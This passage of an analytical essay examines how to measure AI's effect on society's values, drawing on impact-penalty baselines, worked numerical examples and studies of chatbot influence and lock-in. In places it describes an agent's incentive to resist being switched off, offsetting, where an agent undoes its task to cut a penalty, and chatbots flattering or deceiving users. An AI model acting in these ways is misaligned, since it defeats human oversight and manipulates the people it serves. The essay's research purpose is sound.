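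If AI led to the end of view C and the appearance of view D, people would still have three views to choose from, so counting the available views would miss the loss of C. Truncated relative reachability would count that loss, and the arrival of D would not cancel it. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent destroys one option and creates another, its empowerment can stay the same, so a penalty for reducing empowerment can miss the damage.

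The main difficulty is finding out what people could still come to value. Krakovna and colleagues could not calculate relative reachability exactly outside small gridworlds, so they suggest using a representative set of states. An analyst could similarly choose a list of moral and religious views and check whether each still has teachers, followers and legal protection. AI might improve some of these results, because a chatbot that can explain a fading tradition well, in any language, may keep it available to people who would never have met a follower.

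Losing an option is not always bad. If nobody in a society could any longer be persuaded to approve of slavery, an unweighted measure would count that loss the same as the end of a peaceful religion. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about keeping some states reachable than others. For a society, those weights would come from people whose values AI may already have changed.

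## Resetting the baseline or judging how values changed

An agent can gain by undoing its own task under an inaction baseline, but it has no reason to clean up after itself under a stepwise one. Krakovna has proposed two ways to avoid this trade-off. Both keep the inaction baseline, so an agent that has left a door open still gains by closing it, but they try to stop the agent from also undoing its task.

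### Paying for a task that stays done

One proposal is to reward the agent for every step on which the task stays done, as in the earlier example, where it gets 5 points for each step the vase is safe. Krakovna reasons that designers can't list everything an agent should avoid but can reasonably be expected to describe what it should achieve.

The vase example supports Lindner and colleagues' worry that the agent may then ignore later harm. Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so with β = 1 the agent can lose at most 1 point per step, while it gains 5 if the vase is safe. If the only safe shelf blocked a fire exit, the agent would still put the vase there. A reward of 0.7 points per step would make the agent sensitive to further harm again, but a designer would have to know in advance that the rescue itself brings a penalty of 0.67 per step to choose that figure.

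Designers could not use this way of rewarding a robot for one that sorts parcels all day, because there is no moment after which the sorting "stays done".

The incentive to resist being switched off can also be large. An agent that earns 5 points per step and has 15 steps left would lose 75 points if it were switched off, or 65 after the penalty, whereas an agent that has already collected a single reward of 50 points has no more reward to lose. Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the problem of offsetting was still unsolved, and that researchers needed a new baseline that would prevent undesirable offsetting while allowing the desirable kind.

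### Starting the comparison again

Krakovna also proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The new baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since that moment. In the conveyor belt example, the agent earns its 50 points when it takes the vase off the belt, so the new baseline contains a safe vase, and putting the vase back would be a deviation. An agent on its way to the shop earns nothing until it arrives. Until then, the door is still closed in the baseline, so closing the door reduces the agent's penalty.

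This can fail if designers add small rewards along the way to help the agent learn. If they gave one for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open and the agent would have no reason to close it. Krakovna therefore assumes that rewards are rare and come only for the task itself. The method also needs an inaction rollout at each restart. Otherwise, an agent that reached the shop before the wind rose would escape the penalty for the broken vase.

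### A public decision as a reset

For a society, the nearest equivalent of the reward is a public decision, such as a referendum, that accepts the values people have reached so far. Later comparisons would start from the date of that decision. This is an inference from the work on agents.

Suppose the invented society makes such a decision in year 5, when support for the value is 47.5%. Without AI from then on, support would rise by 1 point a year and reach 52.5% in year 10. Actual support is 55%, so the reset reduces the measured deviation from 5 points to 2.5. The baseline now includes the 2.5 points that AI added before the decision.

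Resetting the baseline stops a penalty from pushing the society back towards values it has decided to leave behind. But the result depends heavily on how often the society resets. A yearly reset would leave a deviation of only 0.5 points, the same as reviewing one release at a time, so companies that want low readings would favour frequent resets.

The new baseline also describes a society that stops using AI in year 5. The 52.5% figure assumes nobody reacts to the loss, which is doubtful if people have come to depend on AI.

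People can also end up accepting more change than they voted on. In the version of the example where the gap grows by 5% a year on its own, the gap is 2.76 points in year 5. Those points would have grown to 3.53 by year 10 without any further influence from AI, and the reset puts all 3.53 in the baseline.

### What the decision is worth

AI may have shaped the opinions behind the decision. Suppose the society decides by a simple majority vote on the value itself. With AI, support passes 50% before year 7, but without AI it would not reach 50% until year 10. A vote in year 7, 8 or 9 succeeds because of AI. The result is one of AI's effects, so it is poor evidence that people would have accepted those effects without AI's influence.

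It would be better to tell people how much AI contributed to the change in their views and ask whether they accept the way their views changed. But someone would first have to estimate how those views would have developed without AI.

A decision made right after talking to a chatbot is even weaker evidence. *Deflecting the Value Compass* distinguishes the values that are active while someone makes a decision from their broader priorities, which usually change over years. The chatbots' effect on personal focus had faded by the next task. Someone who discussed a ballot question with a chatbot and then immediately filled in a postal vote could help pass a lasting law because of a temporary shift in values. A waiting period would help with brief effects but not with slow ones.

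Users' approval of AI is an uncertain guide too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received positive ratings more often than usual. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". A quick rating involves much less deliberation than a referendum, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI.

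The model of Tomašev and colleagues suggests another reason for caution. When conditions drift steadily, the gap between a user's values and the assistant's estimate of them settles at 1/λ times the drift per step, where λ is the speed at which the assistant updates. This gap does not depend on α, the strength of the AI's influence. At the default settings, it is 10 steps' worth of drift whether users lag 20 steps behind current conditions (α = 0) or 40 (α = 0.1). Simulated users rely on an assistant as long as it seems to match their values, so their continued use does not show how far it is holding them back.

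### Legitimate and illegitimate change

A rival approach judges how values changed instead of how far they are from a baseline. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by Ammann, argues that values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI is increasingly able to affect them. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

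Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. Ammann proposes self-determination as the test. A change is illegitimate if people cannot steer the process and correct its course, or if something seriously impedes them from doing so.

Suppose David falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he takes a course and comes to love the music. He could have stopped at any time. Now suppose instead that a streaming service plays him jazz because the licences are cheap, and hides everything else. He may end up with the same taste, in which case a measure of how far his taste moved would score both changes equally, even though he had much less control over the second.

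Self-determination does not settle every case. If David signs a contract that forbids him to give up jazz, his present self is in control but his future self is not. Another objection is that people don't want their deepest values to change at all, and that apparent changes in values are mostly changes in how people pursue those deepest values. But people often cannot tell which of their values are the deepest. They have also been wrong about morality before, which is a good reason to keep the option of changing their minds.

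### How change can be obstructed

Ammann's account of obstruction builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's concept of value collapse. People notice things that relate to what they value. When they replace a rich value with an explicit measure, such as education with grades, they pay more attention to what the measure covers and less to everything else. They then miss the experiences that would show them what the measure leaves out, so they have less reason to revise the measure.

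AI could strengthen this effect by pursuing explicit measures more thoroughly and in more areas of life. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong qualities. An AI system that ranks applicants by the existing criteria would put that candidate near the bottom, and nobody would notice that the criteria were wrong. An assistant that recommends hobbies to suit a user's present tastes could similarly narrow the user's life.

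Measuring collective values carries the same risk. A regulator that tracks support for a few listed values may overlook a new one.

### Whether the no-AI path comes back

Judging how values changed seems to avoid the need to forecast a world without AI. Sharma and colleagues came close to doing this when they used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation got the lowest rating for distorting value judgements if the AI helped the user clarify their own values, and the highest if the user systematically handed their moral judgement over to it. These ratings do not depend on what the user would have thought without AI.

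The most common severe problem was a potential to distort users' view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers detected no cases of actual distortion in value judgements. But they could recognise such cases only from signs in the conversation, such as regret, and a user who had fully adopted the AI's judgement might not express any. They acknowledge that transcripts usually don't show users' authentic values and that their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

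Judging whether AI made the difference again requires a comparison with the no-AI path. Suppose a chatbot flatters a woman into a view that her friends would have talked her into a month later. The process was bad, but the lasting effect on collective values may be zero. Claims of obstruction depend even more directly on a forecast, because showing that AI prevented a change requires knowing that the change would otherwise have happened.

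In the invented society, 1 of AI's 5 points comes directly from conversations with chatbots. If flattery or deception accounts for 0.4 of that point, its total effect is about 0.67 points, because influence between friends turned 3 direct points into 5 in the earlier calculation. Examining the conversations could reveal the deception, but estimating how far it spread requires a forecast. It is also unclear whether the friends' values changed legitimately, since they heard a sincere argument from someone a chatbot had deceived.

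*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a related difficulty in training AI on people's moral judgements. Developers should ideally follow legitimate changes in those judgements and may want to ignore illegitimate ones, but they need to know what caused a change to tell which kind it is. They could give later answers more weight if people's answers shift because they have worked out what they think, whereas a training method that tolerates noise is more suitable if the answers vary at random.

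### Nine centuries of changing values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to build AI that keeps up with value change instead of limiting it. They worry that AI trained on present-day judgements will entrench today's moral mistakes. Their test environment contains 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, and two language models to represent the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st. To compare the models, the researchers turn each one's answers to about 5,000 moral questions into 19 numbers.

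The environment sets three tasks, in which each step represents a century:

| Task | What the AI must do | What its score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | Keep up with changing values | How close the AI is to the current century |
| Predict | Anticipate later values | How close the AI is to later centuries |
| Coevolve | Interact with simulated people who also learn from it | How close those people come to later centuries |

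Extrapolating trends did not reliably beat retraining the AI on each new century's answers. On the Predict task, the best extrapolation scored 29.5 and retraining scored 23.3 when the researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. With direct preference optimization, an alternative method, retraining scored 31.7 and the best extrapolation scored 31.3. The researchers call these results exploratory. Their historical models also reflected past value trends only to a limited extent, and nearly all the text was in English.

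The Coevolve task again uses a no-AI baseline, taken from recorded history, which shows how values changed without AI until recent decades. The task uses this record both to move the simulated people forward in time and to score them. When used for scoring, the baseline becomes a standard for what people ought to value. The score counts whatever later centuries believed as progress, although Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress. An AI that led the simulated 13th century to better values than any century has held could therefore lose points. This method also cannot score today's AI, because there are no records of future values.

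### Feedback and lock-in

Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on *ProgressGym*, later studied with a different team what happens when AI and people keep learning from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it has partly learned its opinion from them, so they count their own evidence twice. If

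(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

the group is certain not to settle on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

This result is about facts, whereas a question of values may have no correct answer. The simulations are more relevant to values. In them, a hundred agents, each played by a language model, discussed contested political topics with an AI authority that summarised the agents' views back to them. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion.

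Evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers examined a year of conversations with ChatGPT models through a public website. The moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less diverse among users of GPT-4 but more diverse among users of GPT-3.5. Diversity trends generally turned downward when a new version replaced an old one. This part of the study uses the trend just before each switch as its baseline, so it can show what effect a new version added but not what effect chatbots had already had. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because other changes could have coincided with the switches.

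A small measured effect can also hide a loss of adaptability. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. A population with weak AI influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while one with strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed poorly adapted and kept using its assistants. A comparison with the no-AI path while conditions were stable would not have shown this difference. Assistants that updated their estimates faster reduced the problem.

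### Using several baselines together

Comparing the same society with more than one baseline can reveal changes that a single baseline misses. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people in simulated societies, using value profiles from the World Values Survey. Measured from their first two conversations, hardly any of these characters changed their values. With GPT-4o, the most stable model, only 1.9% changed even by the stricter test. Measured from the original survey profiles, however, many moderate characters had moved towards traditional and survival-oriented values. Much of the distortion had therefore happened before the measurement of drift began.

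The table applies three baselines to the invented society after ten years. The last column adds up ten one-year comparisons made without rollouts.

| What AI does | Change from the start | Gap from the no-AI path | Sum of yearly readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 points a year | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds support at 40% | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Adds 0.5 points a year, and the gap grows by 5% a year | 16.3 | 6.3 | 5 |
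| Adds 0.5 points a year, and the main parties adopt the value early | 21 | 11 | 5 |

In the second row, a company could truthfully report that values had not changed since its products arrived. Only the other two columns show that AI blocked a change. In the last row, the yearly readings miss 6 of the 11 points, so analysts should look for a delayed effect such as the parties' decision.

Forecasting errors can produce similar disagreements. In the earlier example, a ten-year forecast of the no-AI path is typically off by 3.9 points, so the 1.3-point difference in the third row could easily be an error. A 6-point difference is harder to dismiss, though still not conclusive. Analysts should choose their baselines before they see the results, so that nobody can report only the most convenient one.

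Kanwal and Tran combine a baseline with tests of process. They propose that an AI system should satisfy five conditions. It should not set a person's wants, goals and values against each other, and the person should later endorse what happened. It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and it should keep options open when it is unsure what the person wants. The remaining condition limits the system's influence. If Δₜ is the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences and those expected under a reference policy, then

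Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

where B and δ are limits that someone has to choose. The reference policy could be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when people's existing path already leads to harm, for instance through addiction or discrimination.

The conditions partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Later endorsement alone would let an AI turn someone into a conspiracy theorist who is glad of it, but the conditions on factual beliefs and influence could rule this out. However, the limit on influence adds up the distance at every step, so a 5-point change that lasts for ten years uses 50 points of the allowance B. A system close to its limit could therefore gain by reversing a change that people wanted to keep, which is another form of offsetting. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed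 of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap.

Requiring an AI to pass every test can also stop it from acting at all, as Carroll and colleagues found when they required every version of a person to prefer the AI's actions to inaction. A company could instead add the penalties together. In year 10 of the invented society, the starting-state baseline is 40% support and the no-AI path is 50%. If the company penalised its models equally for the distance from each, the total would be 10 points at any level of support from 40% to 50%, so the models would get the same penalty for stopping all change as for leaving the society alone.
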